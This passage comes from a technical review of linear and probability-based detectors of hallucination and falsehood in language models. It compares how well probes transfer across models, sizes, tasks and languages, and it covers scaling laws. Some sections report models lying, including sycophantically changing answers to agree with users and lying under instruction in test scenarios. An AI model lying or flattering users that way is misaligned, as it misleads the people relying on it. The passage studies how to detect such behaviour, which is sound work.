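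In a further experiment, *CHORD* divides the eight models by size. The small group includes Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B. The medium group includes Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, and the large group includes Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-35B.

| Trained on | Tested on | CHORD | InterrogateLLM | Best standard trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Medium | 0.776 | 0.713 | 0.605 |
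| Small | Large | 0.766 | 0.727 | 0.587 |
| Medium | Small | 0.769 | 0.710 | 0.606 |
| Medium | Large | 0.783 | 0.727 | 0.595 |
| Large | Small | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.618 |
| Large | Medium | 0.780 | 0.713 | 0.609 |

CHORD transferred in every direction, scoring 0.04 to 0.08 higher than InterrogateLLM. Transfer from large models to small ones worked slightly better than the reverse, but direction made almost no difference between the medium and large groups.

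These figures don't isolate the effect of size, because the groups also differ in family. The medium group has no Llama model and the large group has no Ministral model. Every pair of groups shares at least one family, which may be why the standard detectors did better here than when a whole family was missing. CHORD did slightly worse than in the family test, perhaps because it had only two to four source models to learn from instead of five or six. However, the four small models were no better as sources than the two medium or two large ones.

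### Similar errors without a shared direction

GURI's results show that different models' errors produce similar patterns in their output, either in the probabilities or in the words. They are not direct evidence that the models share a truth or uncertainty direction. Rotating a network's activations without changing its output would leave every GURI score the same, but it could reduce a linear probe trained before the rotation to guessing. Plain confidence is an even simpler detector, and it works to some extent on every model tested here without using any direction in activation space.

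CHORD's results are more relevant to the question because CHORD uses activations. But its score depends in a complicated way on many layers, tokens and blocks. For example, activations might change more sharply from layer to layer before a wrong answer, and two models could share this pattern even if their truth directions were perpendicular.

*CHORD* also compares the models' activations without using labels. For each of 5,000 examples, it finds the ten most similar examples in each of two models and counts how many are the same. The overlap was 3% to 11% with plain averages and 17% to 30% with averages weighted by the distances between tokens, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. The models seem to group examples in partly similar ways, but some agreement would be expected from the text alone because they were answering the same questions. A close match also did not guarantee good transfer,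 since the token-weighted averages often matched best but the averages that also used layers and blocks transferred best.

### What each method needs from the new model

The methods differ a lot in how much access they require to the model that wrote the answer.

| Method | Access to the model | Extra answers to generate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a separate reader model | Text of the answer | None |
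| Semantic entropy | Text of several sampled answers | Typically ten |
| Plain confidence | Probability of each chosen token | None |
| LOS-Net | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens, and the chosen token's probability and rank | None |
| GURI | The same, plus the text of the tokens | None |
| CHORD | Activations at several layers and tokens | None |

Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured about 1.9 seconds for Mistral-7B to write one short answer, while LOS-Net needed about 0.00001 seconds to score it.

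Some companies provide token probabilities for models whose activations they keep private, so GURI and LOS-Net can work on those models but CHORD cannot. Uncertainty heads usually cannot either, because they need attention weights as well as token probabilities. When trained on GPT-4.1's own answers, GURI averaged 0.718 and LOS-Net 0.674. Goldshtein and colleagues report transfers only among the three open-weight models, so it is unknown whether GURI would work on GPT-4.1 after being trained on an open-weight model. One obstacle is that the open-weight version of GURI rescales each log probability using the average and spread over the entire vocabulary, while OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the ten most likely tokens.

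CHORD reduces the need for labels but not for access to the model, so when labels are easy to get, training an ordinary probe on the new model is much simpler.

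## Training the same kind of probe on models of different sizes and makers

Several studies have used the same method to train a new probe on each of many models. Their results show how many labels each model needs and how accurate its probe becomes.

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark studied several sizes of one model family and concluded that language models represent truth linearly "at scale." Later studies covered many more models.

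### Twenty models and a million labels

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used minimal pairs of true and false statements, which differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version replaces "United States Army" with "United States Marine Corps". The false answer is always the true answer for some other subject, so a probe gains little by learning that certain answers tend to be false.

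The statements cover 37 relations, such as birthplace and political party, and Wu and Wei tested the probes on relations absent from the training data. A classifier given only the text can still predict some labels from the wording. It has an AUROC of 0.85 on one test relation, a person's given name, as in "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi."

Wu and Wei built new data because existing safety datasets were too easy. On the 14 public datasets they could check, a classifier that only counted words scored at least 0.70. On half of those datasets, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 with 32 labels, which left little room for more labels to help.

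They compared two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activations at the end of the prompt. The all-layer probe scores each token using every layer, smooths the scores across tokens, and takes the highest. On Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

### How error falls with size and labels

Wu and Wei measure a probe's error as E = 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. On logarithmic axes, the errors of the seven Qwen2.5 models lie close to a straight line, which means that they follow a power law:

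E(N) = A N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A = 0.15 is the error expected for a model with one billion parameters, and α = 0.22 sets how fast the error falls as N grows. Doubling the size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. Halving the error requires a model about 23 times as large.

E(N) is the floor that a probe approaches as labels accumulate. With D labels, the expected error is

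E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

where B = 3,400 for Qwen2.5. With no labels, the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. As D grows, the fraction shrinks toward 0 and the error approaches the floor. A larger model has a lower floor and also gets near it with fewer labels, because D is multiplied by √N.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the floor is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22) = 0.098 and the fraction is 3,400 / (3,400 + 1,000 × 2.65) = 0.562. The expected error is therefore

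0.098 + 0.402 × 0.562 = 0.324

For a model with 72 billion parameters, the floor is 0.059, the fraction is 0.286 and the expected error is 0.185. The smaller model's probe should reach an AUROC of about 0.68, and the larger one's about 0.82.

The measured gap was wider. The 72B model's error had dropped below 0.15 by about 800 labels, while a curve fitted to the 7B model alone gives an error of about 0.37 at 1,000 labels. Over all 70 combinations of model size and label count, the label law's predictions were typically off by 0.030 and at most by 0.115. The law also sometimes put the models in the wrong order. The 7B model needed about 6,200 labels to reach an error of 0.20, twice as many as the 3B model. The law is therefore only a rough guide to any one model, especially when labels are scarce.

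With 1,000 labels, the developer should also choose the simpler last-token probe, because the all-layer probe overtook it only at 10,000 labels on the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. On the 7B model, the last-token probe needed about 100 labels to bring its error halfway from chance to its error floor, while the all-layer probe needed about 2,100. The same law describes how both probes' error changes with model size, but the last-token probe's law for the number of labels needs an extra constant because its error falls more gradually.

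### Differences between families

The other four families also follow the size law, each with its own constants. The table gives results for the all-layer probe. The errors at 8 billion parameters come from each family's fitted line.

| Family | Models | Largest size ÷ smallest | Error after doubling the size | Error at 8 billion parameters | Labels to get halfway to the floor at 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
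| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | × 0.76 | 0.057 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | × 0.79 | 0.072 | 440 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | × 0.86 | 0.094 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | × 0.89 | 0.106 | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | × 0.93 | 0.086 | 510 |

A probe on a Qwen3.5 model would make about half as much error as one on an OLMo-3 model of the same size. A developer therefore can't predict a probe's accuracy from the model's size alone.

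Some of the slopes are uncertain. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to just two neighboring Qwen2.5 sizes, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and it stabilized only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. Only the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families span that range. The label law's √N, an exponent of 0.5, is also a compromise. When Wu and Wei fitted the exponent separately for each family, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.64.

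A probe's error depends on the model's training as well as its size. The last-token probe's error on OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps of pre-training to 0.111 in the released base model. With 100,000 labels, errors on the post-trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models were 0.60 to 0.87 times those on the base models. Laws fitted to the base models overestimated the Instruct models' error in all 56 cases, by 0.084 on average. Most deployed assistants are post-trained, so developers would have to fit the laws to post-trained models.

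The error may fall with model size because larger models know more facts. A probe can't detect whether a statement about an obscure soldier is true if the model has no information about that soldier. Another of Wu and Wei's datasets offers a partial check. It tests for sycophancy, with an assistant agreeing with a user's true or false claim, and includes only facts that the smallest Qwen2.5 Instruct model judged correctly. On these facts, the error still fell with size, and faster than before (× 0.75 per doubling), which suggests that the larger models' extra knowledge is not the whole explanation. But many of these facts may have been lucky guesses, because a model guessing at random would judge both statements of a pair correctly a quarter of the time, and only about an eighth of the pairs passed.

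### Predicting the probe for a model not yet tested

Wu and Wei also fitted the size law to the smaller models in a family and used it to predict the error for the next size up. With the most labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. Across all numbers of labels, 47% were within 0.02. A difference of 0.02 is considerable when the error is about 0.06.

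Models of neighboring sizes often have similar errors, so a fair baseline is to assume that the next model's error will equal the last one's. With this baseline, 49% of predictions came within 25% of the true error, compared with 72% for the law. The law's advantage was greater across larger gaps in model size. From the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, the law predicted the 72B model's error to within 0.02 in 73% of cases, compared with 18% for the baseline.

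These results help show how much labeling a transferred probe could save. Suppose a probe from another model has an AUROC of 0.80 on the truth statements. To match it with an all-layer probe, a developer would need about 6,200 labels on Qwen2.5-7B but only about 480 on the 72B model, so the transferred probe would save much less on the larger model. It would save less on both models if the developer trained a last-token probe instead of an all-layer one, since the last-token probe does better with few labels.

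The share of performance a transferred probe keeps also depends on how well trained the comparison probe is. By the label law, a probe trained on the 7B model itself would score 0.676 with 1,000 labels and 0.902 with a million. The transferred probe's above-chance performance would be 170% of the first probe's but only 75% of the second's.

### One direction carries most of the signal

The scaling laws describe how well a probe works, but not what signal it uses. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) examines that signal in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models read factual and hallucinated responses from three datasets, TruthfulQA and two collections of dialogues, instead of writing their own.

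For each model and dataset, they subtracted the average activation on factual responses from the average on hallucinated ones. This difference, δ, is the same kind of direction that a mass-mean probe uses. They then trained classifiers on different parts of the activations.

| Parts of the activation used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only δ | 0.834 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| All directions, without regularization | 0.928 |
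| All directions, with regularization | 0.952 |
| All directions except δ | 0.499 |

Regularization penalizes large weights, which discourages a probe from fitting noise. The single direction δ gives 74% of the above-chance performance of the best probe in the table.

A linear probe would almost have to fail this test, so the fall to 0.499 doesn't prove that the other directions contain nothing useful. Because δ is the entire difference between the two classes' averages, removing it leaves both classes with the same average in every direction. The other directions can still help when δ is available. For example, the coordinate along δ might be 1 + t for hallucinated responses and −1 + t for factual ones, where t depends on the topic, and a second coordinate might be t. The second coordinate alone can't separate the classes, but subtracting it from the first gives 1 for hallucinated responses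 and −1 for factual ones.

This is the same tilt that lets logistic regression cancel interference from topic, and it probably accounts for most of the gap between AUROCs of 0.834 and 0.952. When Lee and colleagues corrected δ for the covariance of the activations, using an estimate designed for limited data, the AUROC rose to 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap.

More complicated classifiers didn't help. A small neural network scored within 0.002 of the regularized logistic regression in every case, and none of the 12 alternative designs that Lee and colleagues built did better. A developer with a new model can reasonably start with the simplest probe for this kind of data.

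The best layer to probe differs between models. On Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues got the best results from layer 18 of 28, close to the layer 19 that Wu and Wei found for their truth statements. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best layers were 12 to 14 of 32, much earlier in the network. Always using the middle layer still gave an average AUROC of 0.941, only 0.011 below the best layer.

### The same result on 25 models

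Lee and colleagues repeated the logistic regression on 25 Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.865 for Qwen2-0.5B to 0.979 for Llama-3.1-70B. No model scored below 0.91 on either dialogue dataset.

They describe the increase with size as monotonic, but there are small exceptions. On one dialogue dataset, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.965 and the 8B version 0.970, and Qwen2.5-32B also did slightly worse than the 14B version. The general trend agrees with Wu and Wei's results and with the finding that larger readers are usually better at detecting errors in other models' text.

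The high scores depend on the supplied responses. Factual and hallucinated responses may differ in style, which a probe on any model could detect. Length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61, so it doesn't explain the scores, but differences in wording still might. Wu and Wei's minimal pairs guard against this better because the two versions share almost all of their wording. Lee and colleagues also don't mention keeping all responses to the same question together when splitting the data, so some questions may have appeared in both training and testing.

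In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write its own answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions. The direction δ computed from the supplied responses had an AUROC of 0.477 on these answers, no better than guessing, and was almost perpendicular to the direction computed from the model's own answers. Within a single model, the δ directions for different datasets were also nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.12. Lee and colleagues therefore found a dominant direction for each combination of model and dataset, not one direction for all of a model's hallucinations.

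### A two-dimensional version of truth

An earlier study had argued that a single direction is not enough even for simple statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, wanted to explain why truth probes often fail on statements containing "not." They proposed that true and false statements separate along two directions. A general direction, g, distinguishes true from false in all statements. A second direction, s, also distinguishes them, but it reverses for negated statements. Leaving out whatever the statements have in common, the activation is roughly

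h = τg + τps

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones.

Suppose g = (1, 0) and s = (0, 1). A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a direction proportional to (1, 1), while one trained on an equal mix of affirmative and negated statements learns (1, 0).

| Statement | Activation | Score with w = (1, 1) | Score with w = (1, 0) |
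|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany (true) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Madrid is the capital of Germany (false) | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Madrid is not the capital of Germany (true) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany (false) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The first probe is perfect on affirmative statements and no better than guessing on negated ones. If s were longer than g, the probe would do worse than guessing on negated statements, because it would score false ones above true ones. Training on both kinds of statement solves the problem.

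*Truth is Universal* reports this pattern in LLaMA3-8B (base and Instruct), LLaMA2-13B-chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. A classifier built on the two directions labeled simple statements with 94% accuracy. Trained on such statements, it also reached about 95% accuracy in 52 more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct lied in some of these scenarios.

"Universal" means that the pattern appears in models from two developers, not that Llama's g works on Gemma. Bürger has also acknowledged that g may not be a basic feature of the models and could be a combination of several narrower features that happen to agree on the statements tested so far.

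### Uncertainty heads for each model

The same approach works for detectors that don't use the residual stream, such as the uncertainty heads of Shelmanov and colleagues. A small network compresses the attention weights and token probabilities for each token, and a learned marker identifies the tokens in the claim being checked. A transformer then combines information across the answer, and a classifier uses the average of the transformer's outputs over the claim's tokens.

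Shelmanov and colleagues created the labels by having each model write biographies and similar texts, which GPT-4o then split into claims and checked. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for heads trained on English biographies. On this measure, random guessing gets a score equal to the share of claims that are hallucinated.

| Model and language of the biographies | Guessing | Best untrained method | Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | Uncertainty head |
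|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B, English | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Russian | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Chinese | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, German | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The recipe worked on both models. Mistral's head scored higher on English biographies, but Mistral also hallucinated more than twice as often, which raises the score that guessing would get, so its head isn't necessarily better. A head has about 10 million parameters and adds about 5% to the time a model takes to write and score its answers.

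A probe trained on Mistral's attention weights can't run unchanged on Gemma, because the size of its input depends on how many layers and attention heads the model has. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads supplies 1,024 attention weights per earlier token, while one with 40 layers of 16 heads supplies 640.

Even if two separately trained models had the same layout, attention heads in the same position would not correspond. Only a few of Mistral's attention heads had more than a negligible correlation with hallucinations, and an uncertainty head that had learned to rely on those few would take its input from arbitrary attention heads in another model. A probe that used only token probabilities would be easier to transfer, as LOS-Net and GURI showed.

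The training labels also come from one model's own mistakes, which is another reason to train a separate head for each model.

### Why regular scaling doesn't make a probe portable

The scaling laws can't be evidence that the Qwen2.5 models share a truth direction. If each model's activations were rotated differently, without changing its output, probes copied from one model to another would fail. But last-token probes newly trained on each model would do about as well as before, and their errors would still fall with model size along almost the same line.

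The geometric results have the same limitation. Each model can have one dominant direction, or a plane with one general direction and one that reverses under negation, without those directions matching between models.

These studies show that linear probes can detect truth in many models from several developers, and usually better in larger ones. That makes transfer possible, because a probe can work only on a model whose activations contain something for it to detect. Testing whether the directions correspond requires training a probe on one model and applying it to another, as in the experiment that applied a frozen probe from a 1B Llama model to a 70B one. Wu and Wei trained every probe on the model they tested it on. Their data would suit a transfer test well, because Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B both have a width of 5,120, so a last-token probe from one would run on the other unchanged.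 If it failed, a second test using a map between the two models' activations, fitted on neutral text, would show how much of the failure came from mismatched coordinates.

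## What happens when the model stays the same and the task changes

Most of the cross-model tests so far trained and tested a probe on the same kind of question. They can show that a signal exists in two models, but not how general it is. Researchers can test this by keeping the probe on the same model and changing the task. Mismatched coordinates then can't explain a failure, because the probe reads the activation space it was trained on. If the old probe fails but a new probe trained on the new task works well, the old probe must have learned something specific to its own task.

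### Seven tasks and six domains

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini. The models answered questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, passages of text, biology and math word problems. For each dataset, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict whether the model's own answer was right, then tested it on the other six.

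Probes transferred fairly well among three datasets of factual questions, but most other transfers caused large losses. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh did not solve the problem, nor did a more complex detector with 16 small networks and a gate that chose among them. Mrykhin and Malykh's prompt embedding probes also scored weakly on new datasets.

Azizian and colleagues then considered a user who wants the probe to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. On a task that was not in its training data, a probe with the usual cut-off accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A very cautious cut-off, calibrated on several other tasks, reduced the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of right answers.

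Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found a similar failure with individual neurons. Earlier work had reported that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward blocks could predict hallucinations on trivia. Vaddi and Vaddi looked for such neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of six domains. They measured each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by the length of its output weight vector, then trained a logistic regression on these contributions with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misclassified sentence about finance.

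The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
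| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Vaddi and Vaddi describe this as a loss of about 28%, but they calculate it from the raw AUROCs, and chance is 0.5. The classifiers kept only 22% of their advantage over chance.

The paper concludes that different domains involve different hallucination neurons, and suggests that legal and science questions transferred best because both require structured reasoning. A simpler explanation is that both datasets were multiple-choice. The answer format could also explain why some transfers did worse than guessing. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions. Suppose a model says "yes" too often on code questions and "no" too often on moral ones. A classifier that detects "yes" would then find errors on code questions but mistake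 correct answers for errors on moral ones. Some of these scores are imprecise because the smallest test set had only 26 examples.

Both studies argue that probes for different tasks use different parts of the activations, but the drop in AUROC is better evidence of task-specific probes than the comparisons of weights. Azizian and colleagues found that most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, and most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of their coordinates. A cosine of 0.5 is still far higher than chance would produce in 3,584 dimensions. Sparse probes also exaggerate differences, because when many coordinates contain the same information, the penalty keeps a few of them somewhat arbitrarily. Even when Vaddi and Vaddi retrained their classifiers on the same domain with new random seeds, the selected neurons overlapped by only 47% on average.

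### Detectors that recognize the task

A detector can score well on a mixed dataset by recognizing the task, if some tasks produce more hallucinations than others. *RAGTruth* (2024), the corpus that Rathmayr and colleagues used, mixes three tasks. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of descriptions, 52% of question-answering responses and 46% of summaries.

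Dubanowska and colleagues therefore built a classifier that flags every description and no other responses. Its AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.732 for ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses attention to the source text and changes made by the feed-forward blocks. On the three tasks separately, ReDeEP scored only 0.636, 0.395 and 0.577. The prompts for descriptions contain JSON data, and a linear probe could detect these prompts perfectly from Llama's activations.

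They then trained detectors on the pooled RAGTruth data and tested them on SQuAD, which contains questions about supplied passages.

| Detector | AUROC on pooled RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |
| Classifier on sparse-autoencoder features | 0.711 | 0.485 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.749 | 0.552 |

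All the detectors fell close to chance on SQuAD, but they were weaker to begin with than their pooled scores suggest. Within a single RAGTruth task, logistic regression scored only 0.64 to 0.69 at its best layers. At the layer that worked best on the pooled data, it averaged 0.58 on the task it was trained on and 0.52 on the other two. Much of the apparent drop on SQuAD therefore came from losing a cue about which task an example belonged to.

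The same problem may affect Rathmayr and colleagues' results. Their AUROC for each generator apparently combines the three tasks, so the probe and the text-only baseline could both be performing well partly by recognizing the task.

### Training on many tasks at once

If a probe trained on one dataset learns that dataset's cues, training on many different datasets should help, because a cue that works on one will often fail on another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama-2-7B-chat in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. Their probes used the outputs of selected attention heads while the model processed answers the researchers supplied, half of which were wrong.

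Liu and colleagues first trained a probe only on TruthfulQA. Its accuracy was 82% on TruthfulQA but 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 tasks. The eight test datasets belonged to three tasks that were not in training: answering short questions, summarizing, and completing sentences or stories. Accuracy on these eight datasets rose to 69% with logistic regression and 70% with a difference-of-means probe, compared with 65% from asking the model whether the answers were correct. The difference-of-means probe reached 74% on Llama-2-13B-chat and 77% on Mistral-7B.

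Variety mattered more than volume, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

Liu and colleagues see this as support for a universal truthfulness direction, whereas Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several irreconcilable ones. Their results differ less than their conclusions do. When Liu and colleagues added training examples from the test datasets, logistic regression reached 79%. The probe trained only on other tasks kept 66% of that above-chance accuracy, so a useful part of the signal, but not all of it, carried over to new tasks. Azizian and colleagues also had only six other datasets to train on, and their probes had to predict errors in the model's own answers.

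Liu and colleagues usually had a GPT model write the false answers for datasets that had only correct ones, so GPT's style may have been a common cue in many of their datasets. A probe that detected this style could work on a new task without detecting falsehood. On one set of news summaries, a fine-tuned model told true from false with 99% accuracy, which suggests an easy cue. Style is less likely to explain the difference-of-means probe's 83% on SciQ and 73% on a story-completion dataset, because these datasets come with their own wrong answers.

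Liu and colleagues also changed the model and the task together, but only by fine-tuning the same model. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat to judge truthfulness, then applied the original model's frozen probe to the fine-tuned version on the eight test datasets. The logistic regression probe's accuracy rose from 69% to 75%. Fine-tuning for this task probably made true and false answers easier to separate along the probe's existing direction.

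### Kinds of truth and kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues asked which kinds of truth share a direction. They assembled true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical behavior. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the probe trained on each kind had an AUROC above 0.95 on that kind and worked well on the other four.

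These probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In the sycophancy dataset, a model answers a science or math question, then changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies here because the user now expects false ones.

In the other direction, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which is worse than guessing because the dataset reverses the usual labels. Flipping the probe's scores would raise its AUROC to about 0.72, so it had evidently learned something about literal truth.

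A probe trained on all the datasets together still worked well on all of them. A hypothetical model with two coordinates shows how this is possible. The first coordinate is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. The second is 1 for statements that count as honest in their context and −1 for those that count as lies. Each probe below is a difference of means.

| Statement | Activation | Counts as honest? | Ordinary probe, w = (2, 1) | Inverted probe, w = (−2, 1) | Joint probe, w = (0, 1) |
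|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, no instruction | (2, 1) | Yes | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| False, no instruction | (−2, −1) | No | −5 | 3 | −1 |
| True, told to be dishonest | (2, −1) | No | 3 | −5 | −1 |
| False, told to be dishonest | (−2, 1) | Yes | −3 | 5 | 1 |

The ordinary and inverted probes each classify their own statements perfectly and get all of the other's wrong, but the joint probe classifies all four correctly. So a probe can fail to transfer between two tasks even when a single direction works for both.

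The success of a joint probe doesn't prove that the tasks share a feature either. A joint probe can be a sum of narrower probes, as long as each one's output varies little on the other tasks' examples. When Azizian and colleagues added up their probes for seven tasks, the sum worked about as well as a probe trained on all seven. Ying and colleagues found some evidence that their general direction is a mixture of this kind. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along most of the narrow directions slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly weakened it. They also trained their joint probe on examples of every kind of lie, so its success is only weak evidence that it would detect a new kind. Liu and colleagues' test on held-out tasks is better evidence of generality.

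Post-training widened the gap between sycophantic lying and other falsehoods. Probes trained on every kind of truth except ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. So after post-training, a truth probe can still work on simple statements, as Du and colleagues found, but detect a narrower range of falsehoods.

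### Comparing probes by their scores

The same study suggests a better way to compare two probes than the angle between their weights. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data, the similarity of probes A and B is

similarity = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

The correlation between two probes' scores on the test data is barely affected by differences between the probes in directions along which the activations hardly vary. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98, so they seem to be nearly opposite. But the second coordinate has little effect on the scores, so their correlation is +0.98.

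In Ying and colleagues' experiments, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A fairly close fit is to be expected, because probe B was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so another probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's must also do well. A developer can't use the measure to predict whether a probe will transfer to an unlabeled task, because it requires a probe trained on that task. The results do show that the low cosines between Azizian and colleagues' probes could understate how much the probes have in common.

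### Layers and instructions

Whether a probe generalizes also depends on the layer and the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were already almost perfect on such statements at layer 4, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. They worked on both kinds only from the middle layers onward.

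*Truth is Universal* describes a general truth direction and a second direction that reverses for negated statements. At layer 12, each explained about a third of the variation related to truth, but in later layers the general direction dominated. The two directions therefore seem to be equally important only during one stage of the model's processing.

Instructions also changed the probes' directions. Poulis and colleagues gave the model either a bare statement or the same statement after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the probes trained on the two versions were almost perpendicular. Adding the question also helped some probes generalize. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements without the question and 1.00 with it. A probe trained on equations with two operations transferred weakly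 to facts without the question but reached 0.96 with it.

No instruction made the probes work well on tasks that require several steps. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Two cities can be checked one at a time, so the model may not need to count them.

These results matter for transfer between models because a researcher has to choose a layer in each one. A researcher who picks the layer with the best score on the training task could end up with an early layer whose probe reverses on negated statements. A failure on the new model might then reflect a poor choice of layer or prompt, so it would not show that the model lacks a similar truth direction.

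### From French to five other languages

Changing the language changes a question's words but not its meaning. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained linear probes on French questions to predict whether a model's own short answers were correct, then applied them unchanged to five other languages. Each probe takes a weighted average of the activations from all layers at the answer's last token. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-8B, with scores in parentheses for probes trained on the test language.

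| Test language | MKQA (search questions) | Global-MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 0.82 (0.83) | 0.74 (0.77) |
| English | 0.70 (0.78) | 0.72 (0.76) |
| Polish | 0.73 (0.82) | 0.75 (0.79) |
| Russian | 0.80 (0.79) | 0.72 (0.80) |
| Japanese | 0.64 (0.87) | 0.72 (0.79) |

The French probe kept almost all of the above-chance performance in Spanish, but only 38% in Japanese on MKQA. Performance generally fell with distance from French, although Russian on MKQA was an exception. Removing the middle layers from the average reduced performance most, which agrees with other evidence that these layers depend least on the language of the text.

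Transfer across languages is better here than most transfer across domains, perhaps partly because the questions are translations of one another, so a probe that detects difficulty would transfer well. The probe seems to detect more than difficulty, because it did worse on MKQA when it read only the question. In Russian, for example, it scored 0.72 before the answer and 0.80 after it.

The transferred probe also had little advantage over plain confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.81 in Spanish, 0.79 in Russian and 0.81 in Japanese on MKQA. The probe's probabilities were usually closer to the true rate of correct answers, but on the Russian exam questions they were off by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.14 for a probe trained on Russian. Kyriakou and colleagues found that these errors depended mainly on how much the model's accuracy differed between the two languages. Accuracy can also differ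 between models, which is another reason to choose a new cut-off after transfer.

### How much the wording gives away

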